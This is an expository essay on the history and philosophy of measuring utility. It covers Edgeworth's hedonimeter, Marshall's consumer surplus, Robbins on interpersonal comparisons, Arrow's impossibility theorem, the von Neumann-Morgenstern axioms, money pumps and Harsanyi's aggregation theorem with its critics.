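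He then imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that continuously records the intensity of a person's pleasure as the height of a curve. The person's happiness over a period is the area between the curve and the zero line. Two hours at a height of 3 followed by four hours at a height of 1 would give 10. The utilitarian total is the sum of these areas for every sentient being, from the present into the infinite future. Jevons reviewed the book, calling it very remarkable and its fearless use of mathematical physics "quite surprising".

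Like Bentham's products of intensity and hours, the area requires an intensity scale with a true zero and equal steps above it. Adding different people's areas also requires a common unit.

Edgeworth replied to Jevons that comparing a person's pleasure today with their pleasure last year involves the same kinds of difficulty, and as many, as comparing it with someone else's. He added that we know less about other people's pleasures but can observe more of them, and that taking more readings can improve accuracy even with a poor instrument.

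Taking more readings reduces random errors but can't correct a scale with the wrong unit. Suppose Ann can distinguish fifty steps between indifference and her greatest joy, and Bob can distinguish ten. Ann's joy may be five times as great as Bob's, or she may just notice finer differences, as a piano tuner does with pitch. Under Edgeworth's rule, her joy counts for five times as much in either case, and however many more observations we made, we couldn't tell whether it should.

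The size of the unit of utility affects how a utilitarian would divide income. Edgeworth compared the utilitarian's task to distributing fuel among engines of different efficiency to produce the most energy. Suppose a utilitarian splits $90,000 of yearly income between Ann, whose utility is 2 ln(income), and Bob, whose utility is ln(income). Their marginal utilities are 2 divided by Ann's income and 1 divided by Bob's. These are equal, and total utility is greatest, when Ann has $60,000 and Bob has $30,000.

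Edgeworth concluded that utilitarianism does not necessarily favour equality. He also claimed that a wide average proves that people who exercise a higher intellect have a greater capacity for pleasure, although nobody had an instrument for taking that average. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, finds the same reasoning applied to races, sexes and classes, and argues that the apparent neutrality of science served to justify existing hierarchies. Edgeworth took his view of which people are the efficient engines from the opinions of his time, not from the fuel problem itself.

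When a bargain has only a few parties, as when a union negotiates with an employer, competition does not settle the terms. Edgeworth therefore also proposed a more modest use for the sum of utilities: arbitrators should seek the terms that give the greatest total utility, counting everyone concerned.

The philosopher T. H. Green thought there was no sum of pleasures to aim at, because each pleasure is over before the next begins and nobody can ever enjoy the total. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick replied that each hour is also over before the next begins, yet hours can be added. That seems right, and the area under the hedonimeter's curve is a sum of this kind. But we can check with a clock that one hour is as long as another, whereas Edgeworth could only postulate that his units of pleasure were equal. Sidgwick himself thought that people's comparisons of their own pleasures were rough and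 often mistaken.

### Marshall's shillings

Alfred Marshall, who taught economics at Cambridge, kept the marginal analysis and dropped much of the psychology. In later editions of his *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, he often wrote "satisfaction" where he had earlier written "pleasure". People also spend money out of duty, affection and habit, and he did not want readers to think that economists had to be hedonists.

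Marshall held that economists measure the strength of a motive by the amount of money just enough to make a person act, and never measure a state of mind directly. If a man cannot decide whether to spend a few pence on a cigar, a cup of tea or a ride home, the three motives are equally strong for him at that moment.

He used this idea to estimate something close to total utility. In his best-known example, a man would buy one pound of tea a year if the price were 20 shillings a pound, two pounds if it were 14 shillings, and so on. The actual price is 2 shillings a pound, so the man buys seven pounds.

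| Pound of tea | Most he would pay for it (shillings) | What he pays | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Second | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Fourth | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Fifth | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sixth | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Seventh | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 14 | 45 |

The tea is worth 59 shillings to the buyer and costs him 14. Marshall called the 45-shilling difference consumer's surplus. Calculating it takes more information than the price, because it depends on what the buyer would have bought at prices he never faced.

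The utility of each pound of tea is λ times the most the man would pay for it. We can therefore convert the 59 shillings into an amount of utility by multiplying by λ, but only if λ is the same for all seven pounds. Marshall assumed that it was. Strictly, λ rises as the man spends, because he has less money left for everything else.

This hardly matters for tea. A clerk on £100 a year has 2,000 shillings, so spending 14 shillings on tea takes 0.7% of his income. With logarithmic utility, λ is 1 divided by the money he has left, so buying the tea raises λ by about 0.7%. Spending half his income would double it. Marshall mentioned a case, which he credited to the statistician Robert Giffen, where the assumption fails badly. When the price of bread goes up, very poor families may buy more of it because they can no longer afford meat.

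Consumer's surplus fails even more badly for water. A person needs two litres a day to survive. A woman with $400 might offer all of it for that water, and a man with $2 million might offer all of his. Measured in dollars, his surplus would be about 5,000 times hers, though both would be paying to stay alive. Consumer's surplus is a reasonable measure of what someone gains from cheap tea, but it can't measure the total utility of anything they would give up everything for.

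### Pigou's part of welfare

Marshall's successor at Cambridge, A. C. Pigou, tried to say how much of human welfare this kind of measurement covers. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he defined economic welfare as the part of social welfare that can be related, directly or indirectly, to "the measuring-rod of money". Welfare as a whole also includes the quality of people's work, their relations with each other and much else that they don't buy.

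He knew that the boundary was untidy. If a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her wages, national income falls, even if she does the same work. He also accepted that economic welfare can rise while total welfare falls, for instance when better-paid work makes people's lives worse in other respects. But he claimed that, without specific evidence to the contrary, a change that raises economic welfare probably raises total welfare too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

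This is a claim about where the burden of proof lies. It allows an economist to study the measurable part of welfare first, but its usefulness depends on how often the other parts move in the opposite direction, which Pigou had no way of counting.

### Perry on interests and price

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry instead started with value in general and treated price as something that develops out of it. *Economic Value and Moral Value* (Perry, 1916), a long article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, moves from the generic sense of "value" to interests and their measurement, then to alternative uses, exchange and price. Perry next criticises the arguments for "social value" and finishes with two moral standards, an economic one and a higher one.

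In *The Moral Economy*, Perry (1909) had already defined goodness as the fulfilment of an interest. He counted any attitude for or against something as an interest, such as wanting, enjoying or fearing it. He defined moral goodness as the fulfilment of an "economy" of interests, by which he meant interests organised so that they can be fulfilled together.

Perry explained how interests lead to prices most fully in *Economy and Economics*, a chapter of his much later book *Realms of Value* (1954). Some interests require a person to have a thing to herself. Two hungry people, for example, can't both eat the same loaf. A person with such an interest needs the thing and will make an effort to acquire it. Most of what she already has can serve more than one interest. A farmer can eat a cow, milk it or, if a neighbour is willing, trade it for an acre of land.

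Suppose that, on his own scale, the farmer's interest in the cow is 10 and his interest in the acre is 14. On the neighbour's different scale, his interest in the acre is 9 and his interest in the cow is 12. They swap, and each believes he has gained. The price of a cow is now one acre. Perry argues that the two things have the same price because they are unequally useful to each man, who needs what he gets more than what he gives up. The price includes none of the four numbers, and it would be the same if the farmer's interest in the acre were 140 instead of 14.

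Money extends this to everything on the market. Calling something "a hundred dollars' worth" places it in a class of things that exchange for one another. The class has no single value in terms of people's interests. Perry observed that the same hundred dollars' worth may be negligible to one man and more than another dreams of having.

This is also why Perry opposed the idea that price measures a thing's value to society. The economist B. M. Anderson had defended a version of this idea. In *Social Value* (1911), he treated economic value as one kind of value, alongside legal, moral and aesthetic value, and denied that exchange was its essence. Perry granted that price depends on many minds and that each individual has to accept it as a fact. But he thought that anyone who treated a hundred dollars' worth as one definite value for society had invented an entity to stand for a complicated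 set of relations. This seems correct. A traffic jam also depends on many drivers, and each of them has to accept it as a fact, but this doesn't imply that there is an additional, collective driver.

Perry's *General Theory of Value* (1926) gave several tests for comparing interests. One object is better than another if the interest in it is more intense, if a person prefers it, or if it satisfies a more inclusive set of interests. Inclusiveness has the advantage of not needing a unit of measurement. If one arrangement fulfils every interest that another fulfils, plus one more, it is better, however strong or weak the interests are. Perry gave this test special importance in his ethics, and it suits his idea that morality organises interests so that fewer of them conflict.

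Its weakness is that it applies only when one set of interests contains the other. In the clinic with a single dose of medicine, one arrangement saves a limb and the other shortens a cold, so neither fulfils all the interests that the other does. To choose between them, we again have to compare the intensity of different people's interests.

The later chapter also shows how an economy can succeed by an economic standard and fail by a higher one. Perry described an economy as providing for people's needs as fully as possible at the least cost, through reciprocity in which everyone who takes part gives something and expects to gain. Charity and the care of dependents lie outside it, "however admirable on other grounds", because recipients give nothing in exchange. He counted unemployment as a failure even in economic terms. Suppose every possible trade has taken place and an orphan with nothing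 to offer is still hungry. No further exchange would help her, but her hunger is an interest like any other, so anyone who judges by all the interests affected must count it.

For Perry, economic and moral value therefore both come from interests. Moral value takes in every interest, while price takes in only the interests of people who have something to give in exchange. He told of a New York businessman who said that brains are cheap because anyone could hire a college professor for $5,000 a year. Perry answered that something can be valuable without being expensive.

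### Where price and moral value come apart

Price and moral value can differ for at least three reasons. The market gives more weight to the desires of people with more money, people can strongly desire things that are worth little, and some goods are not for exchange at all. These are separate problems, since one could be fixed without changing the others.

The shopper's condition implies that the most a person will pay for a small benefit is its utility divided by λ, the marginal utility of money. If utility is logarithmic in income, a clerk on £300 a year will pay three times as much as a clerk on £100 for a benefit that gives them equal utility, so his greater purchasing power gives his desire three times the weight in the market. Marshall used two such clerks to make the same point, observing that the poorer one will walk to work in much heavier rain before he pays for a ride.

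Marshall replied that differences between individuals tend to cancel out in large groups. If a bank failure costs the people of Leeds £200,000 and the people of Sheffield £100,000, we can reasonably estimate that Leeds suffers about twice as much, unless the losers in one town were richer. Marshall concedes the objection by allowing this exception, but we can meet it by comparing groups with similar incomes or by weighting their money.

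Pigou went further and concluded, as Bentham's view of wealth implies, that moving income from a rich man to a poor man of similar temperament increases total satisfaction. He favoured such transfers as long as they did not reduce national income. Like Bentham, he set aside differences in sensitivity, here by specifying "of similar temperament", which excludes people like Edgeworth's efficient engines.

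The sociologist Charles Cooley wrote in 1913 that market values reflect the whole history of the market, so weighting the money would not have satisfied him. If a ruling class has long controlled wealth and fashion, it influences what everyone wants as well as what they can afford. Cooley compared people who would reform only the distribution of income to a city that takes its water from a polluted river and hopes to avoid typhoid by laying clean pipes.

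The American economist Thorstein Veblen objected to the psychology that economists had inherited from Bentham's followers. In *The Limitations of Marginal Utility* (1909), he wrote that economists pictured people as clear-sighted calculators of pleasure and pain, and treated ownership and free contract as part of the nature of things. He argued that people's wants depend on institutions and habits, which change. Suppose a man wants a bigger carriage because all his neighbours have one. What he will pay for it reflects the customs of his street, so it isn't independent evidence that those customs are good for him.

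Defenders of marginal utility answered the objection about pleasure. An essay in *Economic essays*, a volume in honour of the economist John Bates Clark, argues that the theory requires only that each person have one consistent scale of preferences, "good or bad, wise or foolish". The derivation of the shopper's condition supports this, since it doesn't mention pleasure. But anyone who defends the theory this way can no longer claim that the scale measures something worth having. The man who lives to harm his rival can also meet the condition, by spending his money so that the last dollar spent on each good does the same amount of harm.

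Anderson's definition has a similar consequence. He defined a value by its power to motivate, so a craving and a moral conviction are both values, and the greater is the one that has more influence on what a person does. But he thought that examining our motives could change how strong they are. In one of his examples, a baseball fan who believes in keeping the Sabbath is tempted by a Sunday game. One motive may overpower the other and leave him uneasy, or he may examine what lies behind each, which may change the strength of both. If he bought his ticket before doing this, the price measured a desire he might not have kept.

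Marshall accepted that desire and satisfaction differ, but he thought economists had to use one imperfect measure for both because nobody could measure either directly. Pigou believed that the two are roughly in proportion for most purchases, and that the main exception is satisfaction in the future. People want a present satisfaction more than an equally large and certain one some years away, so what they will pay for the later one understates how much it will satisfy them. He concluded that the state should protect natural resources for people not yet born. These replies deal with people who misjudge what will satisfy them, but not with the man with the rival, who may get exactly the satisfaction he expects.

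Cooley criticised the market, but he rejected the simplest version of the idea that some goods are not for exchange. He denied that honour, beauty and friendship belong to a separate realm that money cannot reach. A man who saves to pay a debt instead of buying a good dinner is spending money on his honour. Families give up a mother's health to support the children, or a daughter's opportunities to send a son to college. Cooley thought that only people whose wealth spares them such choices could imagine that nobody makes them.

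He denied that demand could produce the higher goods, even when people are willing to pay for them. A higher wage will attract more typists, but a poetry prize is much less likely to produce a great poet, because the ideals and training that make one come from outside the market. Likewise, he thought no society could leave raising children to market demand.

Perry similarly argued that a man can transfer his house to someone else as so much space, but not as the object of his own affection. The sale price covers what the buyer gets, which may be less than what the seller loses. If the owner would never sell, the house has no sale price.

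Anderson noted that it sounds odd to put exact ratios on moral worth, such as calling one noble deed three and three-eighths times as good as another. Yet courts do something similar. He cited a Missouri justice of the peace who fined people $5 for being drunk and $25 for being drunk and swearing. No one takes this price list to mean that five offences of the first kind equal one of the second. The fines rank and discourage offences, and people can use them for this without believing that the offences can be added up.

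Pigou's definition puts whatever people will not sell in the part of welfare that money does not measure. (Later writers gave reasons why people should not price certain goods even when they can.) He presumes that total welfare rises and falls with economic welfare unless there is evidence of a conflict. This presumption is least convincing when a policy turns something people used to do for each other into something they sell. If neighbours who once looked after each other's children begin to charge for it, measured economic welfare rises by the amount of the fees, but the measure omits any loss of friendship.

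## Utility as a ranking, and its return as a number, 1930s to 1970s

Pigou wanted to move income from the rich to the poor because he thought the poor would gain more satisfaction than the rich would lose. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, denied that any observation could support that comparison. Many economists came to agree, and some stopped measuring satisfaction. Numbers for utility came back in the 1940s, derived from people's choices among gambles, and in 1955 John Harsanyi used them to argue for adding up people's utilities, as utilitarians do.

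### Robbins on comparing satisfactions

Robbins accepted that each further loaf matters less to the person who gets it. But economists had gone on to conclude that a rich man gets less satisfaction from his last pound than a poor man gets from his, which compares one person's satisfaction with another's.

If we disagree about whether A prefers n to m at certain prices, we can ask him, or offer him the choice and watch what he does. But asking won't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, because each may claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction, and neither man can look into the other's mind.

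Robbins thought that people rely on convention when they compare one another's satisfactions, as they do every day. When democracies set taxes, for example, they assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Suppose a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower one. Robbins thought we could call this view hateful but could not show that it was false. (Edgeworth had made a similar claim about people of higher intellect.) Robbins was willing to assume equal capacities because the assumption is convenient, but he wrote that being told it was a scientific fact filled him with "unutterable fury".

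He added that even if a policy were proved to increase total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to adopt it. In a 1938 comment on a paper by Roy Harrod, he wrote that their differences had very slender practical implications. An article on Mises Wire argues, against the usual account, that he never called comparisons between people meaningless.

Robbins's argument works better against some comparisons than others. We can't look into other minds to check that they feel anything either, yet we don't conclude that other people's pain is a convention. If one man has crushed his hand and another has a paper cut, their injuries, behaviour and similar nervous systems are evidence about who is suffering more. The economist Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons by appealing to common sense, and tries to make them precise by using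 Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in happiness as the unit. His appeal to common sense seems right, but it supports only judgements of "more" and "much more", which are not enough to add up utility across people.

### What a ranking leaves out

John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, also at the London School of Economics, set out to explain demand without measuring satisfaction. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) starts from Pareto's proof that behaviour reveals a scale of preferences but no particular set of utilities. If a person ranks five positions, we can number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and her behaviour will fit both series equally well. In symbols, for any strictly increasing function f, u(x) > u(y) exactly when f(u(x)) > f(u(y)).

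The shopper's condition still holds after this relabelling. Let U be her utility from bread and cheese together, with marginal utilities U₁ for bread and U₂ for cheese. If we replace U by f(U), the marginal utilities become f′(U)U₁ and f′(U)U₂, and the factor f′(U) cancels from their ratio. Hicks and Allen called this ratio the marginal rate of substitution and defined it without mentioning utility, as the amount of one good that would just make up for losing a small unit of the other. The shopper does best when this rate equals the ratio of the prices.

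A ranking alone can't establish diminishing marginal utility. In the earlier table, one to five loaves had total utilities of 10, 18, 24, 28 and 31, so each loaf added less than the one before. Squaring these totals preserves the ranking but gives 100, 324, 576, 784 and 961. The loaves now add 100, 224, 252, 208 and 177, so the second adds more than the first. Likewise, the logarithm of income and income itself rank incomes in the same order. From rankings alone, we can't say that a person's next dollar adds less utility than her last one, so Pigou's argument fails even before it compares two people.

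Sums have the same problem. Suppose Ann ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, and Bob ranks them C, B, A. The table first assigns 3, 2 and 1 to each person's best, middle and worst policy, then changes the numbers without changing either ranking.

| Numbers used | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both people's original numbers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann's squared | 10 | 6 | 4 |
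| Bob's squared | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Square roots of both | 2.73 | 2.83 | 2.73 |

Each policy comes out on top under some labelling, and neither person has changed their mind about anything.

None of this proves that satisfaction has no intensity. In *Value and Capital* (1939), Hicks used Occam's razor to argue that economists should do without quantities of utility because they can explain market behaviour without them. He added that anyone with other grounds for believing in such quantities, as a utilitarian has, was free to use them. The 1934 paper had already suggested that the older theories of public finance could return as a special case if an explicit ethical assumption were added. Economists who later treated the sum of utilities as a discredited idea claimed more than Hicks and Allen had shown.

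### Arrow's theorem

When people's rankings are the only information, majority voting can fail to combine them into a ranking for everyone. Kenneth Arrow began *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) with this problem. Suppose three voters choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers cold war to hot war to disarmament, and the third prefers hot war to disarmament to cold war. Majorities of two to one then prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, so no option ranks highest. Arrow noted that a test then popular with economists, which asks whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers, can also contradict itself.

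He proved that the trouble is general. In the version of the theorem that textbooks now use, a method for combining rankings should meet four conditions:

- It gives a complete and transitive collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
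- No one is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

With at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no method meets all four.

The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob, and three options, x, y and z. Suppose Ann prefers x to y, Bob prefers y to x, and the method ranks x above y. By the third condition, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way. Now let Ann rank the options x, y, z and Bob rank them y, z, x. The method ranks x above y, and it ranks y above z because both people do. By transitivity it ranks x above z, so Ann's preference prevails on that pair although Bob prefers z to x. Similar steps show that her preference prevails on every pair, which makes her a dictator. If the method instead ranked x and y equal, the same two rankings would still put x above z. Ann's preference would then prevail on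 that pair and, by the same steps, on x and y, which contradicts the tie. If Bob's preference had prevailed on x and y, he would be the dictator.

Most attempts to avoid this result give up the third condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose five voters each give 2 points to their favourite option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x, so y beats x by 7 points to 6. If the two voters move z to the bottom, x beats y by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank x against y. Scoring this way treats a gap in the ranking as a sign of strong preference, which the third condition forbids.

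A utilitarian who has only rankings can't tell which patient at the clinic would benefit more from its one dose of medicine. Suppose the rich man has a cold and the poor woman may lose a limb, and then suppose their conditions are swapped. Each patient wants the dose in both cases, so their rankings are the same. A method that uses only rankings must therefore make the same choice in both cases, and in one of them it gives the dose to the person with the cold.

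Arrow accepted this restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and contrasts it with Sen's view that a planner judging social welfare may need to compare how well off people are. Ng wrote in 1971 that the theorem holds because it takes only rankings into account (quoted in Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*). Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames unreflective positivism for the independence condition and for the belief that the theorem had made the study of social welfare a dead end.

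This seems the right way to read the theorem. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to construct a social quantity to maximise from rankings alone, but it leaves open whether people have richer information. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately, on an interval scale with its own arbitrary unit and zero, does not remove the impossibility. A method whose results don't depend on those arbitrary choices can't weigh the size of Ann's gain against the size of Bob's loss.

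Arrow also held that deciding what to put into the method is itself a value judgement. He distinguished a person's tastes, which concern what she consumes, from her values, which include her views about fairness, and thought that markets respond only to tastes. A ranking by values can include things that are none of a person's business. A man's dislike of factory smoke on his land has the same form as his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa, so someone has to decide which of these should count.

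### Numbers from gambles

According to Moscati (2013), economists developed the modern idea of an interval scale for utility between 1909 and 1944, while others were replacing measurement with rankings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 construction of such a scale depends on a few axioms about lotteries.

L ≽ M means that a person likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ∼ M means that she is indifferent between them. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms below are in the form most textbooks use.

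| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | She prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Her ranking has no circles |
| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the middle one |
| Independence | L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0 | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged |

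Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, because the unit and the zero are arbitrary. We then vary the chance of A in a gamble between A and C until she is indifferent between the gamble and B for certain. If this happens at 70 per cent, then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

If another outcome, D, is as good to her as a 25 per cent chance of A and otherwise C, then u(D) = 0.25. We can now predict how she would choose between an even chance of B or D and an even chance of A or C, though she has never made that choice. By independence, we can replace B and D with the gambles she finds equally good. The first option then gives her a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 chance of A, or 47.5 per cent. The second gives her a 50 per cent chance, so she should prefer it. The expected utility of each option is its chance of yielding A after this replacement.

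Squaring the numbers would no longer work, because B would have a utility of 0.49 while the gamble she finds equally good would still have an expected utility of 0.7. Only changing the unit or the zero point keeps every such pair equal, so the numbers form an interval scale.

Continuity rules out the strictest version of Mill's higher pleasures. Suppose someone would not risk losing poetry for any amount of push-pin. Let A be a life with both, B a life with poetry alone, and C a life with neither. She prefers A to B, but she prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Continuity requires some probability at which she is indifferent between B and the gamble. There is none, so expected utility can't represent her preferences with one number per outcome.

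### Money pumps

The usual argument for transitivity is that a person with circular preferences will pay for a series of swaps that takes her back to where she started. But she can avoid this if she foresees the swaps. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently holds A. She knows that the trader will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging a dollar each time. She also knows that she would accept the last swap, so accepting B means ending up with A. Since she prefers C to A, she stops at C, having paid one dollar for something she likes better.

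In 2020, Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works on someone who plans ahead. In a pump of this kind, a person has A, and she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader first offers to leave her alone for a dollar. If she refuses, he offers B for A and leaves if she accepts. If she refuses that too, he offers C for A. She knows she would accept C at the end, so she would accept B to avoid ending up with C. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers A less a dollar. So she pays, although she could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing every offer.

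This gives her a good practical reason to avoid circular preferences. It is a weaker reply to Temkin, who doubted whether "better than" is always transitive, because no one loses money from facts about which car is better unless someone trades on them.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by conceding that the naive sum of utilities had not withstood the criticism of Pareto's school. He then used the new numbers to recover a sum. His theorem concerns a fixed population and, in the version that Greaves sets out, has three premises:

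- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the expected-utility axioms.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Pareto principle.)

Harsanyi himself wrote of preferences rather than of what is good for people. The theorem is the same either way.

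The reason for the sum is easiest to see with two people. If two lotteries give Ann the same expected utility and give Bob the same expected utility, the Pareto principle makes them equally good overall. So overall value depends only on Ann's expected utility a and Bob's expected utility b, and we can write it as F(a, b). Now consider a lottery that gives them (a, b) with probability p and (c, d) otherwise. Because the overall ranking obeys expected utility, the lottery's value is pF(a, b) + (1 − p)F(c, d). But Ann's expected utility is pa + (1 − p)c and Bob's is pb + (1 − p)d, so its value is also F(pa + (1 − p)c, pb + (1 − p)d). The two expressions are always equal only if F has no curvature, which means that

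F(a, b) = αa + βb + a constant.

The Pareto principle makes the weights α and β positive.

Suppose a prioritarian instead adds the square roots of people's utilities in each final outcome. She values a coin toss that gives one person 1 and the other 0 at 1, however it lands, and a guaranteed 0.5 for each person at 1.41. She therefore prefers the guaranteed outcome, although Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5 either way and are indifferent between the two options. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must reject this rule.

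The theorem doesn't fix the weights. If we double all of Bob's utilities, they still describe the same choices, and halving β then keeps the overall ranking the same. We can always choose units that make both weights 1, so an unweighted sum doesn't show that Ann and Bob count equally. An overall ranking that counted Ann a million times as much as Bob, on any scale, would satisfy all three premises. To get from a weighted sum to the utilitarian one, we need a common unit for people's well-being and a principle that equal gains count equally whoever gets them. Greaves accepts this objection and notes that later versions of the theorem add a premise of this kind, called anonymity.

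Harsanyi tried to supply the comparison with a second argument, in which an impartial observer ranks societies as if she had an equal chance of being each person in them. Suppose one society gives three people utilities of 10 each and another gives them 4, 14 and 18. The average is 10 in the first and 12 in the second, so an observer who maximises expected utility chooses the second. John Rawls later argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose the one whose worst position is best, which here is the first. The observer can do either calculation only if she can compare being Ann, with Ann's tastes, to being Bob, with his. The argument therefore still faces Robbins's problem, which is now the question of what she would be imagining when she made that comparison.

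### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Suppose Ann is indifferent between $50,100 a year for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of $100,000 and a 30 per cent chance of $10,000. The gamble pays $73,000 on average, so she is willing to give up about $23,000 of average income to avoid the risk. Extra money may add less and less to her well-being, and logarithmic utility would produce almost exactly this choice. Or each dollar may add the same amount and she may simply dislike risk. In either case, if $10,000 has a utility of 0 and $100,000 has a utility of 1, her choices among gambles give $50,100 a utility of 0.7.

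This is why Sen and Weymark objected to calling Harsanyi's sum utilitarian. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and everyone's utility for gambles is the square root of their well-being. An outcome that gives Ann 100 and Bob 0 has a total well-being of 100, while one that gives each of them 36 has a total of 72. But their utilities sum to 10 in the first outcome and 12 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal outcome higher. His theorem would then refute the claim that overall good is the sum of well-being, and support something like prioritarianism.

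Harsanyi never quite answered this. He wrote that Sen's proposal was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", because Sen used these utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare. Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers other than these utilities could represent. The other replies that they express his own views about welfare levels and the gaps between them, which he knows by introspection.

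Greaves thinks both men relied on doubtful views about meaning. If a term needed its own measuring procedure to be meaningful, Newton's "force" and "mass" would be meaningless, because physicists can't define either without the other. But feeling that a term has a precise meaning doesn't give it one. She compares well-being to the size of cubic parcels. People can agree which parcel is bigger without deciding whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. Doubling the side multiplies the face area by four and the volume by eight. She therefore allows Harsanyi to choose a scale based on gambles. Broome also doubts that people have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, which is what a utilitarian sum requires.

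This defence is persuasive about the word, but it leaves a moral question. Suppose Ann and Bob would feel exactly the same in each of three states of health: bad, middling and good. Ann is cautious about risk and Bob is not, so their utilities are 0, 0.7 and 1 for Ann and 0, 0.5 and 1 for Bob. With equal weights, a treatment that takes one person from bad to middling should go to Ann, because she would gain 0.7 and Bob would gain 0.5. A treatment that takes one person from middling to good should go to Bob, because he would gain 0.5 and Ann would gain 0.3. It seems odd that attitudes to gambling should decide who gets a treatment when no gamble is involved. Different weights can't fix this, because no single weight for Bob makes his gain equal to Ann's in both cases.

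Someone who thinks equal experiences give equal claims must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises as well as his vocabulary. They could say, for example, that Ann's caution reflects her preferences rather than what is good for her, and rank lotteries for both people by the same standard.

### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the expected-utility axioms to the overall ranking. Suppose a hospital has one indivisible treatment, and Ann and Bob need it equally. Giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin to decide is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

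The title of Harsanyi's 1975 reply asked whether welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality. He thought they had none. A difficulty with Diamond's view supports Harsanyi. Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour. The hospital again has to choose between giving her the treatment and tossing a coin, and if tossing is always better, it should keep tossing. Diamond's defender will naturally answer that Bob has already had his chance. But then the history matters, and "Ann gets the treatment after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the treatment because the hospital picked her".

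Broome replies that if being passed over without a chance is unfair to Bob, the unfairness is a harm to him and belongs in the description of the outcome. If the treatment is worth 1 and the unfairness subtracts 0.2, giving Ann the treatment outright has a total value of 0.8, while the toss has a total value of 1 whichever way it lands. The toss is therefore better, and preferring it does not violate independence.

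The problem with this reply is that it can rescue the axiom from almost any counterexample by redescribing the outcomes. Broome limits this by counting two outcomes as different only when the difference could make it rational to prefer one to the other. This limit is sensible, but it means we need a view about fairness before we can tell whether the axiom has been broken.

Redescription is harder to apply to equality. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob gets a treatment, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. Each has the same chance if the toss decides whether both get it or neither does, so Harsanyi's premises make the two lotteries equally good. Someone who cares about equality of results will prefer the second, because it never leaves one person well and the other ill. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto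 principle for lotteries. They could instead call inequality a harm to the person who is worse off, but many egalitarians think inequality is bad even if it harms nobody.

### Weaker premises

In 1953 Maurice Allais described a now well-known problem for the independence axiom. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11u($1m) to be greater than 0.10u($5m), and the second requires the reverse. Defenders of the axiom can say that these people are making a mistake, or redescribe the 1 per cent outcome to include the regret of having turned down a certain million. Others have built theories in which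 people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

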